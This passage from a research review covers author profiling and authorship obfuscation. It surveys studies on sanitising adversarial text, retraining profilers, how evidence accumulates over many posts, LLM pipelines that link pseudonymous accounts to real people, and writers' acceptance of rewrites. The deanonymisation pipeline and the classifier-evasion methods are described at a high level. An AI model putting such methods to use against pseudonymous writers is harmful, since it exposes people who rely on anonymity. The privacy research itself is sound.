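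Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *ExplainableGuard*, had a DeepSeek reasoning model look for odd characters, odd words, broken structure and shifts in meaning before GPT-3.5 classified the text. One attack method's average success rate over three short-text tasks fell from 37.3% to 24.2%. In one example, the model corrected "gurl" to "girl". In another, a film review was mostly favourable but ended with the reviewer hating the film, so the model changed "hate" to "love".

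A reasoning profiler could treat misdirection the same way. If a sixteen-year-old adds a mention of grandchildren to a post about exams, the detail conflicts with everything else, and the profiler can disregard it. Replacing "revise" with "study" leaves no such conflict to correct. Cleaning can also remove evidence that the profiler needs, for instance if the program turns "foty" into "football" instead of "footy". Sample Shielding, ATINTER and ExplainableGuard were tested on tasks such as sorting reviews and news, so it is unknown how much each would help a profiler.

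### Retraining on altered text

A profiler's operator can try to undo an alteration by cleaning the text, or can retrain the profiler on altered texts. If a tool always turns "footy" into "association football", the operator can run the tool on posts by known teenagers and train the profiler on the results. The profiler will then learn to treat "association football" as a sign of a teenage author.

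*A Girl Has A Name, And It's ...* (Zhai, Rusert and colleagues, 2022) tested retraining on authorship attribution. The researchers trained a classifier on 80 posts by each of 15 bloggers and tested it on another 20 by each. They altered posts with two of the tools whose output Mahmood and colleagues had learned to detect: DS-PAN, which simplifies sentences by fixed rules, and Mutant-X, which searches for word replacements that mislead a classifier.

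The table shows how often the classifier named the right blogger, in per cent. Random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Classifier trained on | Unaltered posts | DS-PAN posts | Mutant-X posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered posts | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN posts | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X posts | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Both kinds of altered post | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| All three kinds of post | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

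Against the original classifier, DS-PAN gave 26.0 points of protection and Mutant-X gave 32.4. After the operator retrained the classifier on output from the tool that had been used, DS-PAN's protection fell to 8.1 points and Mutant-X's to 1.0.

Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the extent of the changes. DS-PAN changed more of the text and made larger changes, so its output resembled the originals less, with an average METEOR score of 0.38 against 0.46 for Mutant-X. However, this compares only two tools, which also differ in other ways. Mutant-X tunes its edits to a particular classifier, and by default it stops as soon as that classifier makes a mistake. Its texts may therefore lie just past the classifier's decision boundary, where a small shift in the classifier is enough to recover the right answer.

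How much the operator gains from retraining depends on guessing which tool altered the posts. After training on Mutant-X posts, accuracy on DS-PAN posts was 48.5%, slightly lower than with no retraining. This is an exception to Zhai and colleagues' conclusion that training on altered text tends to help whichever tool was used. Training on everything is safer for the operator, but it lowers accuracy by about ten points on people who altered nothing.

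The style-guided rewrites by Khan and colleagues held up better. Retraining recovered only a quarter of the lost F1 score, perhaps because suppressing each writer's own habits leaves less of a fixed pattern to learn.

### Profilers the writer has never seen

An operator may also use a different kind of profiler from the one the writer prepared for. Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*. They had Mutant-X tune its edits on one classifier, then tried the edited texts on others, with groups of five possible authors. Texts tuned on a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, misled that classifier 93.7% of the time but misled a random forest, which combines many decision trees, only 1.6% of the time.

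The support vector machine gave the most weight to function words such as "by" and "and", while the random forest also relied on how often the letter "a" and the digit 1 occurred. Edits that disturb the features one classifier uses can leave the other's intact.

Haroon and colleagues therefore built a substitute from ten small classifiers that voted, each using 30 randomly chosen features. Mutant-X had to change many features at once to mislead a majority of them. Here the writer uses random subsets to avoid making concentrated edits, whereas in Sample Shielding the operator uses them to resist such edits.

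Texts tuned on the ten-classifier substitute misled the real classifiers 38.0% of the time, averaged over eleven of them, compared with 21.7% for texts tuned on a random forest and 18.3% for those tuned on a support vector machine. They were also changed more, with an average METEOR score of 0.36, compared with 0.42 for the random forest and 0.40 for the support vector machine. Haroon and colleagues believe that transfer requires more substantial changes, which is consistent with the argument for high-confidence adversarial examples.

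Even so, at a 38.0% success rate, the real classifiers still identified the right author most of the time. That average includes a 71.9% rate against classifiers of the same type as the substitute, and the rate against logistic regression was only 15.8%. Haroon and colleagues also expect the random choice of features to make retraining harder, but they did not test this.

### Small leaks over many posts

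Even a rewrite that survives all this usually leaves some evidence behind, which adds up. Log-odds make the sum easy to do, because independent pieces of evidence simply add. If the profiler starts at 50%, then

total log-odds = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

where sᵢ is the evidence that post i gives for the true label. The table uses invented values. Unaltered posts give 1.0 each, rewritten posts still leak 0.2, and posts with an overdone rewrite lean slightly the wrong way, at −0.1.

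| Posts | Unaltered | Rewritten | Overdone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 48% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 38% |
| 20 | over 99% | 98% | 12% |

A profiler that is 55% sure after one post is barely better than guessing, but twenty such posts give log-odds of 4.0, or 98%. If a rewrite cuts the evidence in each post to a fifth, the operator needs five times as many posts to reach the same confidence. If a rewrite overshoots, so that each post points to the wrong answer, the evidence accumulates in the writer's favour. But an operator who retrains the profiler on the tool's output can learn to infer the right answer from the misleading signal.

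Real posts are not independent. Someone who writes about football every day repeats one clue many times. If the evidence in any two posts has correlation ρ, then under simple statistical assumptions (normally distributed evidence that is equally strong in every post) n posts are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, twenty posts count as about 4.2, which gives log-odds of 0.83 and a probability of 70%. However many posts there are, they never count as more than 1/ρ, here five. Accumulation is therefore most dangerous when posts reveal different things.

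### Matching accounts by what people mention

Content clues from different posts can narrow down who the writer is very quickly, because each one rules out people whom the others allowed. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a pipeline that uses this to link pseudonymous accounts to real people or to other accounts. It has four steps:

1. Extract: a language model reads an account's posts and summarises what they reveal, such as jobs, places, interests and habits.
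2. Search: software turns each summary into a vector and finds the most similar summaries among the candidates.
3. Reason: a language model compares the leading candidates in detail and picks one or none.
4. Calibrate: the system estimates its confidence in each match, so that the operator can discard doubtful ones.

The first step is author profiling, and the later steps use the profile to find a name or a second account. Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the share of matchable people whom the system matches correctly.

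In the largest test across platforms, the researchers used 987 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News side. The pipeline then searched for each person's account among about 89,000. At 99% precision, its recall was 45.1%, compared with 4.4% for the search step alone and 0.1% for an older method based on fixed attributes such as city and employer. At 90% precision, the pipeline's recall was about 55%. Recall was higher in a smaller pool, at 68.3% among 1,000 accounts.

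Removing names and links is a small change, and nearly half of these people could still be identified afterward with very few errors. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the people in the study may have been easier targets than most, because people who link their accounts are not trying to hide.

A second test directly measured how the number of shared details affected matching. The researchers took Reddit users who discussed films in both a large general community and smaller specialised ones, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts. The pipeline could use only the films mentioned and the opinions about them. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users whose two sets had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

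Opening a new account may not break the link either. A third test compared posts by the same Reddit users before and after a one-year gap. The pipeline matched about a third of the users at 99% precision, among 10,000 candidates. These tests show how much an ordinary posting history reveals. None of them used rewritten posts, so they don't show how much protection a thorough rewrite would give.

### Rewriting a history as a whole

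Most rewriting tools handle each post separately, so they cannot take into account what the posts reveal together. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, designed a method, AAST, for an attacker who pools many texts. One model condenses each post into a more general version, and another writes four new posts from it. The program discards the half that are closest in style to the original. It then chooses among the rest by looking at the whole set of posts, and prefers the candidate c with the lowest value of

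L(c) = 0.6 · s_partner(c) − 0.4 · s_crowd(c)

Here s_partner is how much the set containing c resembles another set by the same writer, and s_crowd is how much it resembles the most similar sets by other people. A low value means the writer's two sets differ from each other and resemble somebody else's.

The test used posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users, with two sets of posts per user. Given one set, a neural model of writing style ranked all 250 users by how closely their other set matched it. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the right user ranked in the top eight. Random ranking would give 3.2%. KiP and JAMDEC are earlier methods that rewrite each post separately.

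| Posts in each set | Unaltered | KiP | JAMDEC | AAST with Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6 | 17.6 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 38.4 | 14.0 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 63.6 | 27.2 | 11.8 |
| 8 | 100 | 86.4 | 41.6 | 31.8 |
| 16 | 100 | 97.8 | 74.8 | 60.7 |

Both methods slow the attacker's gains from seeing more posts, AAST much more than KiP. With one post in each set, AAST reduced the attacker's success to about chance. With sixteen AAST posts, the attacker succeeded more often than with one unaltered post but less often than with two. Sixteen KiP rewrites revealed about as much as four unaltered posts.

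AAST protects authors better when it chooses which rewrites to publish together, and this advantage does not seem to come from changing more of each post. When Ma and colleagues removed the step that considers the set as a whole but kept the same models and candidate rewrites, identification rose as the sets grew, while the scores for meaning and grammar stayed about the same.

The neural style model had also helped choose the rewrites, which may have made the result look better than it was. Ma and colleagues therefore tried an independent program that uses character n-grams to decide whether two sets have the same author. On sixteen-post sets, its AUC was 0.72 for AAST (with Mistral as the writing model), 0.84 for KiP and 0.90 for JAMDEC. The researchers left stronger adaptive attackers to future work, so nobody yet knows how well AAST would work against an operator who both pools the posts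 and adapts to the method.

AAST also preserves the posts' topics. In one published example, the rewrite still names the writer's disease. The attackers in these tests compared style, but a pipeline like Lermen's analyzes content and could still use the disease and any other details the rewrites preserve.

### When a larger change lasts

A large change outlasts a small one when it removes evidence from the text. If a writer replaces a mention of schoolwork with "I have things to do", no sampling, cleaning or retraining can recover the detail from that post. A change of style lasts longer if it affects the whole text and does not follow a pattern that the operator can reproduce. A thorough rewrite by a popular tool may protect the writer for less time than a few careful edits by hand, because the operator can run the same tool on thousands of texts by people whose traits are known and train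 the profiler on the results.

Small edits can also give lasting protection if they remove the only clue in a short post and the account contains little else. Neither small edits nor rewrites protect the writer for long if the operator saved the original or the writer keeps revealing new details. Suppose a teenager removes every mention of school, but complains in March about sharing a room with a brother, writes in June about saving for driving lessons and mentions starting a first Saturday job in August. Each post could come from many people, and a tool that checks posts one at a time might leave all three alone, but together they suggest someone of about sixteen or seventeen.

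## What will writers accept being done to their own words?

Lasting protection requires the writer to agree to changes in post after post, and writers may refuse a change that would have worked. The invented post "Ugh, my mum's making me revise before footy on Saturday" can illustrate four reasons for refusing:

- Meaning: "Ugh, I have things to do before the game on Saturday" drops the complaint about the writer's mother.
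- Voice: "My mother insists that I study before football on Saturday" keeps the complaint but sounds nothing like the person who made it.
- Appearance: "Ugh, my mum's making me overhaul before footy on Saturday" makes the writer look careless, or like a bot.
- Effort: comparing three suggested versions of a ten-word post can take longer than writing it did.

Meaning and appearance correspond to soundness and sensibleness, except that here the writer judges them. Studies tend to measure only one or two of these reasons, and many rely on judgments from people who didn't write the text.

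### Strangers' texts and one's own

The raters in the 50-person preference study approved of most of the rewrites, but they were rating strangers' comments, so they lost nothing when a rewrite dropped a detail.

People can be reluctant to accept changes even to texts they didn't write. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, asked 721 people to imagine sending a ready-made message to ChatGPT or to a medical booking chatbot. Participants used a slider to choose the original message or one of four altered versions, whose embedding similarities to the original were about 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. They kept the original in 59.1% of the 7,210 answers, chose the lightest alteration in 22.5% and chose the heaviest in 2.3%. Yet they scored as more concerned about privacy than the people in two earlier studies, and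 the instructions explained that the alteration would not affect the chatbot's reply.

Part of this reluctance comes from how the altered texts read. Two of the four programs in the study replaced words or pieces of words one at a time, often ungrammatically. The other two, DP-Prompt and DP-BART, generated a new text. Participants kept the original more often when the alternative came from a word-by-word program, although the researchers had matched the versions for similarity of meaning. One participant wrote, "I chose the sentences which made the most sense written down." The choice of program accounted for about 2% of the variation in answers, and the sensitivity of the message, which ranged from no personal details to several, including a medical condition, for only about 0.3%. Meisenbacher and colleagues left errors and stray characters in the altered texts, so writers might accept changes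 from a more polished tool more often.

Krsek, Kabra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring, Modeling, and Helping People Account for Privacy Risks in Online Self-Disclosures*, had 21 Reddit users run two of their own posts through software that marks phrases revealing something personal, such as the writer's age. Participants agreed with 58% of the marks but altered only 15% of the marked phrases. If they altered only phrases whose marks they agreed with, they altered about a quarter of those phrases. Participants rated the phrases they kept as especially important to the meaning and those they altered as especially risky.

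82% of the participants wanted to use the tool outside the study or would recommend it. Many people disclose things online deliberately, because someone asking for advice about a relationship or an illness has to describe it. Participants asked for suggested wordings that would lower the risk and still tell readers what they needed to know. Some already protected themselves by changing their age, gender or location in posts.

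*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026) also reports effort as a reason for leaving a post unedited. Participants described how a fictional character would respond to an AI estimate of the privacy risk in a post. In nine accounts, the character left the post unedited. One character was reassured because about 20% of the population fitted the description. Another decided that readjusting the post "would take too much time". These are guesses about how someone else would behave, so they show that effort is a plausible reason but not how common it is.

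### Asking for minimal edits

A writer who worries about meaning might ask a language model to change as little as possible. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether models comply. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised a draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. One of their five prompts asked for minimal edits, and another asked for grammar corrections only.

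In a comparison of draft and revision embeddings, the students' own revisions moved the essays a short way in many different directions. The models moved them further and in roughly the same direction, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits or grammar corrections. With the minimal-edit prompt, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%.

In one draft, a student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which no longer followed, and removed the "perhaps".

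The expert comments often concerned content, so a model given them with a grammar-only prompt had mixed instructions. Embeddings also can't fully separate meaning from style, so an essay's embedding may shift because the essay has become more formal. Van Nuenen used the same embedding model on rewritten personal stories and reached a more reassuring conclusion. The rewrites had an average similarity to their originals of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs, which he took as evidence that the models had changed form more than content.

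The two studies judge rewrites by different standards. A rewrite can be far closer to the original than a random story is and still be further from it than the author's own revision would be. The author's revision is the better standard for deciding whether a writer would accept a rewrite, but neither study asked the writers.

### Does it still sound like the writer?

Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let a random 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they liked. The 27 who relied on it heavily rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people without access did, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

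The heavy users' essays were also 68.9% more likely to take a neutral position, according to GPT-4o's classification. Participants chose how much to use the model, so heavy users may have had weaker opinions or less interest in the essay from the start.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can put their voice back into a model's draft. Each of 81 participants chose six writing tasks, such as wedding vows or an apology letter, from a list where personal style matters. They wrote some of these texts alone. For the others, they supplied details, o4-mini wrote a draft, and they edited it to sound like themselves.

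The researchers measured style with LUAR, a system trained to recognise authors that places texts by the same person close together. Editing moved the drafts 0.55 standard deviations towards the participants' own writing and 0.41 away from the model's style. The edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own.

Participants did not seem to notice this, or did not mind. They rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. Their ratings correlated with the LUAR scores at only 0.24. They may have missed some of the model's habits, or LUAR may measure habits that people don't consider part of their voice.

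When asked how they would like to do such writing in future, 58 participants chose editing a draft, 20 chose writing alone and three chose using the draft unedited. On average, participants found writing alone slightly more effortful than editing. Those who preferred writing alone gave more weight than the others to the drafts' lack of originality. But the participants began with a model's text, had invented the details and would never send the letters. What they accepted as their own may therefore differ from what people would let software remove from a post they had already finished.

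A prompt can preserve some of a writer's voice without any editing by hand. Van Nuenen's models changed style about a third less when he asked them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone than when he asked them only to improve a story. When he asked them just to rewrite the story, they changed style about as much as when he asked them to improve it.

The voice prompt was best at limiting what the models tend to add. It roughly halved the increases in emotional words and word length, but it reduced the loss of first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Writers would probably notice added flourishes sooner than missing function words such as "the". The study assessed voice using 13 measures of style, and nobody rated the results.

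### Keeping the voice can keep the evidence

A style-based profiler uses some of the same habits that make a text sound like its writer, so a rewrite that kept the whole voice would also keep those habits. Some of Baumler's participants made drafts sound more like themselves by adopting British English conventions or adding religious language. One inserted wording from a traditional Church of England eulogy. These edits would help a profiler guess the writer's country or religion.

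Van Nuenen's results also suggest that preserving a writer's voice conflicts with making the text hard to recognise. He tested whether software could use measures of style to match each rewritten story to its original among 300. When the models were prompted to improve the story, the software correctly matched 14.3% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, 1.7% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 had changed the style least, so its rewrites kept more of the writer's voice but were easier to match.

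A more direct test comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*. They wanted to release students' forum posts for research without making the authors easy to identify. Their method, SEAMS, tries to keep the style of a group of similar writers and lose the habits of the individual:

1. One model summarises a post as bullet points, and another turns it into a template with the academic content blanked out.
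2. The program finds 20 posts in a similar style and divides them into five sets, with all of a student's posts in the same set.
3. A language model writes one new version of the post from each set, using the summary, the template and the examples.
4. The program publishes the version closest to the average style of the five, after adding a little random noise to that average.

To test whether SEAMS kept the author's voice, 24 college and graduate students compared rewrites of 180 posts. They saw each original beside two rewrites and chose the one that sounded more like the same author, or called them equal. They preferred SEAMS in 71.3% of comparisons with a rewrite based only on the summary and template, and in 67.1% of comparisons with DP-Prompt, one of the two fluent programs in Meisenbacher's study. Agreement between raters was low. The raters also judged strangers' voices from one post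 each, so their choices don't show whether the writers would have recognised themselves in the rewrites.

The researchers then used LUAR as an attacker. It compared each rewrite with other posts by 6,231 students and ranked the students by similarity. If the true author ranks r-th, the score is 1/r. The table gives the average score as a multiple of the average expected from random ranking. The style score comes from a different model than the one SEAMS uses to choose its versions.

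| Version of the university posts | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of style | Attacker's score, times chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70 |
| SEAMS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 35 |
| Summary and template only | 0.87 | 0.08 | 22 |
| DP-Prompt | 0.92 | −0.07 | 21 |

The last two columns show a tradeoff, since the rewrites that sounded least like the students also lowered the attacker's score the most. But the tradeoff was far from proportional. SEAMS halved the score while keeping most of the measured style, whereas the other two methods lost nearly all of the style for a modest further reduction.

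These multiples are less alarming than they look. With 6,231 candidates, random ranking would score about 0.0015, so an attacker who always ranked the true author about tenth would score roughly 70 times chance. After SEAMS, the equivalent rank is about nineteenth.

Protection came with a smaller loss of style on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. DP-Prompt's rewrites had a style similarity of 0.60 there, not far below 0.72 for SEAMS, yet the attacker scored 30 times chance on them, compared with 55 times chance on SEAMS's rewrites. A writer could therefore sometimes gain a lot of protection with a small loss of voice.

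All of this concerns attribution, and the balance may be different for profiling, which depends on habits that a group shares. A sixteen-year-old who starts every other sentence with "So" could safely keep doing it if adults do it just as often. But SEAMS deliberately keeps a post typical of its group, which could preserve the habits a profiler relies on. The groups in this study reflected styles of posting, such as terse technical questions and polite requests for help, and Li and colleagues did not test whether a profiler could infer students' traits from the rewrites.

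### Why content clues often escape the conflict

Writers can often remove a content clue without giving up their jokes, slang or punctuation, as when "stuff to finish" replaces the schoolwork in the invented post. But a rewrite can lose the writer's voice and still leave the content clues in place. Li and colleagues tried a second kind of attacker that matched posts by subject, only among students with a similar style. On the university posts, this attacker scored 6.5 times chance on the originals, 5.9 on SEAMS's output and 6.3 on DP-Prompt's. DP-Prompt removed nearly all of the measured style but kept the subject, as any faithful rewrite does. SEAMS does not remove names or other identifying details, and Li and colleagues tell institutions to do that separately.

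The conflict with meaning remains, and Krsek's participants tended to keep the phrases that mattered most to their message.

### Leaving the choice to the writer

Software can't determine which of these losses a particular writer would mind, which is one argument for tools that suggest changes and let the writer decide. In the doctoral thesis *User-Centered Security in Natural Language Processing*, which includes the Twitter experiments on word swaps, Emmery (2023) argues more broadly for tools built around the writer. A profiler may rely on punctuation, syllable counts or a single word, so people have no reasonable rule of thumb for defending themselves and need software to show them which features matter.

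According to Emmery, security research on language technology mostly serves companies. Researchers often use methods that need more computing power than an average laboratory has, test them on a single platform, or never release a tool that the public can use. Emmery wants tools that protect writers to run on the writer's own computer, so that writers don't have to send the text they want to protect to another company. However, in the tests of adversarial anonymisation, larger models struck a better balance between protecting the writer and preserving the meaning, and many of them are too large for an ordinary laptop.

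AuthorCAAT is an early tool of this kind, though it targets attribution rather than profiling. *Towards the Development of a Cyber Analysis & Advisement Tool* (Day, Williams and colleagues, 2016) described the first version. As the writer types, the program measures the style of the text and lists the sample authors whose writing is closest. The writer can reword the text until their own entry disappears from the list, or until somebody else's appears. They can also translate a sentence into Spanish or Chinese and back, or run it through a paraphrasing tool, and then edit the result.

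Day and colleagues tested automatic rewriting tools but did not study writers' experience of using them. An attribution program identified 54% of 100 bloggers from their original posts, but only 6% to 10% after the posts had been paraphrased once or translated into another language and back. Another program identified which of the three tools had produced a text 86% to 93% of the time, which would help someone running an attribution program adapt to the tools. Day and colleagues expected that mixing tools sentence by sentence would make them harder to recognise, but did not test this.

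A writer who approves every sentence can catch a lost meaning, a strange voice or an embarrassing error, but has to do more work. To reduce fatigue, later versions of AuthorCAAT automated part of the choice. As Wang describes them, the writer picks a target style from a map of writing samples, and the program searches back-translations in eight languages for sentences that move the text towards or away from that style. The search also limits changes in meaning.

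In the dissertation *A Framework Supporting Human-AI Adversarial Authorship*, Packer (2023) studied the problems that frustrated AuthorCAAT's users and then designed an interface to reduce them.

No study seems to have measured long-term use of any of these tools. Krsek's participants reviewed two posts each, Baumler's edited a few drafts, and Meisenbacher's survey took about ten minutes. Day and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people can disguise their style for a short time but find it harder to keep up. It is unknown whether a tool changes that, or whether someone who approves a careful edit to one post would still check suggestions a hundred posts later.

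## How much should a given writer change?

A writer may reasonably refuse an effective edit, because losing the meaning or voice of a post may bother them more than being profiled. Deciding how much to change means weighing conflicting aims, and there are two useful ways to formalize that decision.

### A limit or a price

In the first, the writer decides what chance of profiling they can accept, δ, and looks for the smallest change that meets it:

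minimise d(x, x′) subject to P(profiled | x′) ≤ δ

Here d is the size of the change and P(profiled | x′) is the chance that a profiler gets the trait right from the altered text. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit but maximises U(x, x′), the amount of meaning that survives, which is closer to what a writer wants. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a critique of the European Commission's plan for anonymising Google search data, calls this order of priorities "privacy-first". A "utility-first" approach starts from methods that keep the data useful.

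The second form puts a price on everything:

expected cost = P(profiled) × H + P(noticed) × N + C

H is the harm to the writer if the profiler is right, N is the harm if someone notices the change, and C is the meaning and voice lost in making the change, plus the effort it takes. All three need the same unit, which could be an informal one such as "one spoiled joke".

The numbers in this table are invented. The last two columns use harms of H = 10 and N = 2, then H = 100 and N = 2.

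| Option | P(profiled) | P(noticed) | C | Expected cost, H = 10 | Expected cost, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 90.0 |
| Typos | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 9.6 | 86.1 |
| Word swaps | 0.55 | 0.60 | 2 | 8.7 | 58.2 |
| Generalised clues | 0.35 | 0.10 | 1 | 4.7 | 36.2 |
| Full rewrite | 0.25 | 0.40 | 4 | 7.3 | 29.8 |

When profiling would do little harm, generalising the clues is the best choice, and adding typos is worse than doing nothing. When the harm rises to 100, the full rewrite is best.

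The best option in the table depends on the writer's limit. A writer who accepts a 40% chance of profiling would generalise the clues, because that meets the limit and gives up less than the rewrite. At 30%, only the rewrite qualifies. At 20%, nothing does, so the writer has to relax the limit or not publish the post. A limit is easier to state than a harm, but it doesn't show how much the writer gives up for the last few points of protection.

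### Options that nobody should choose

Some options can be ruled out without weighing the harms. Generalising the clues beats word swaps on all three measures, so a writer has no reason to choose the swaps. Removing every option that is beaten in this way leaves the Pareto front, the set in which no option can be swapped for another without doing worse on at least one aim. Here the front consists of making no change, adding typos, generalising the clues and rewriting the whole text.

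An option must be on the Pareto front to be worth choosing, but that is not enough. Typos are on it because no option with a cost of 0.5 or less gives a lower chance of profiling. However, they never have the lowest total cost, whatever the harms. They beat making no change only if H is above 6N + 10, and at that level generalising the clues already has a far lower total cost.

### When another edit is worth it

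The same arithmetic tells a writer when to stop. Another edit pays for itself if

H × (fall in P(profiled)) > N × (rise in P(noticed)) + (rise in C)

Going from generalised clues to a full rewrite lowers the chance of profiling by 0.10. It raises C by 3, and with N = 2, the greater risk that someone notices adds another 0.6. The full rewrite is therefore worth it only if H is above 3.6 / 0.10 = 36.

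Duan and colleagues use a simpler version of this rule for automatic rewriting. They divide the meaning lost in each round by the protection gained, and argue that a rewriter should stop when this ratio exceeds a ceiling λ. The adversarial anonymisation loop has no such ceiling and keeps editing as long as the profiling model produces guesses, including guesses with little basis in the text.

The team ran the loop on 525 synthetic Reddit conversations using Llama 3 8B, a model small enough for a home computer. DeepSeek, a much larger model, then profiled the results and rated their utility, which combined readability, preserved meaning and freedom from invented details. The team also tried a version in which Llama first judged how well founded each guess was, and the rewriter ignored the poorly founded ones.

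| Version | Traits DeepSeek inferred | Utility (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.4% | 1.00 |
| Loop with the extra check | 21.3% | 0.88 |
| Plain loop | 19.5% | 0.73 |

The checked loop lost about half a point of utility for each point of protection it gained. The plain loop gained another 1.8 points of protection but lost another 15 points of utility, or about eight for each point gained. Five people who compared the two outputs with the originals preferred the checked version in 88.4% of 250 judgements and the plain one in 3.6%. Few writers would accept that much loss for the extra protection, although someone in real danger might.

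### Three writers

A prompt to a chatbot is the easiest case. Nobody is there to notice odd wording, so N is close to zero, and C is mostly the risk of a worse answer. With N = 0 in the invented table, generalising the clues is the best choice until H reaches 30.

The details needed for a good answer vary a lot. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Adanonymizer*, surveyed 221 people in China about 74 kinds of personal information. They found no significant correlation between how risky people thought it was to share something and how much they thought the chatbot's answers would suffer without it. People considered basic personal details fairly harmless and also unimportant to the answer, while health information scored high on both. These are opinions, not measurements of the answers, but they suggest that many details can be left out without making the answers much worse. A teenager who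 wants a revision timetable has to mention the subjects and exam dates, but not the mother or the football.

The harm also depends on who receives the text. Yang, Lihinikaduarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *GuardianAgent*, describe software that checks outgoing messages in the browser and scores the risk of each:

R = L × S × T

L is the likelihood that sending the message conflicts with the site's privacy policy. S is the sensitivity of the data, adjusted for the recipient, the purpose and whether the user chose to send it. T depends on how clear the policy is. The software sends low-risk messages unchanged, blocks high-risk ones and rewrites the rest at one of five strengths, from masking a few items to rephrasing the whole message.

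In one test, Yang's team fed it the same 200 synthetic records in different contexts, with L fixed at 0.7. It passed all of them unchanged when the site needed them for its own service, rewrote 98% when a service provider wanted them for analytics, and blocked 99.5% when an advertiser wanted them for profiling. So the formula responds to context, but its weights are the same for every user, and a record that would embarrass one person and ruin another gets the same score for both.

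The writer of an anonymous complaint about a manager could lose their job if identified, so H might be 100. If the complaint looks doctored to the colleagues who read it, it may lose credibility or lead them to guess who disguised it, so N might be 30. The expected harm is then 39 for generalising the clues and 41 for the full rewrite. When N was 2, the full rewrite had a clearly lower expected harm.

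The gap is so small that the details of the case determine which option is better. A complaint usually needs dates and places before anyone can act on it, so the harm to the writer from making them vague might be far more than 1. If it is above 3, the rewrite becomes the better option again. But a rewrite that keeps those dates would protect the writer less than the table assumes, because colleagues know who was working that day and can identify the writer from a date that would be useless to a stranger's software.

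The third writer has posted under a pseudonym for years. Clues accumulate over posts, so a profiler's chance of guessing a trait should be measured over the whole account. If the history already gives a profiler a 97% chance of getting the writer's age right, and editing the next post leaves it at 97%, even an easy edit isn't worth making to hide the writer's age.

Rewriting everything is hard to justify too. If the account will grow by 300 posts, rewriting them all at 4 units each comes to 1,200, twelve times the harm of 100 that the writer wants to avoid. In the real Reddit histories that Khan and colleagues studied, posts that revealed a trait made up about 3% of the text. At that rate, nine of the 300 posts would reveal one, and generalising the clues in them would come to 9 units. That leaves the style clues in the other 291 posts, and it works only if the writer spots the nine before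 posting them.

### Mutant-X and its fixed weight

Software that alters text automatically also has to strike a balance, and early systems fixed it in advance. Mutant-X, the word-replacing program whose output later researchers used to test retrained classifiers, is a clear example. Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, built it as a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection:

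1. Make altered copies of the text, each with 5% of its words replaced by words of similar meaning and tone.
2. Combine some pairs of copies by joining the first half of one to the second half of the other.
3. Score every copy and keep the best five.
4. Repeat until an attribution classifier names the wrong author, for at most 25 rounds.

The program runs this search up to 100 times and returns the successful version closest to the original. The score in the third step is

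F = 1 / [α × q + (1 − α) × (1 − m)]

where q is the classifier's confidence in the true author and m is the METEOR similarity to the original. The weight α sets the exchange rate between protection and meaning. Suppose one copy has q = 0.6 and m = 0.6, and another has q = 0.3 and m = 0.4. The second protects better and the first keeps more meaning. Mahmood's team set α to 0.75, which favours the second. Any α below 0.4 would favour the first. The team picked the value in pilot tests on a single collection of essays and used it for every writer. The score also has no term for the chance that a reader notices.

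In eight tests with five or ten candidate authors, Mutant-X lowered attribution accuracy by 12 to 64 points, 37 on average. Three earlier systems lowered it by 14 points on average and kept less of the original wording. Most of Mutant-X's replacements were harmless, such as "give" for "provide", but it also replaced "fact" with "hunch" and "toolbox" with "wrench".

The balance held only for the classifier that had guided the search. On the test with the 64-point drop, the same altered texts left the accuracy of a support vector machine unchanged and made two other classifiers more accurate. A writer who expected the same drop with an unknown program would have put a badly wrong number into the cost formula.

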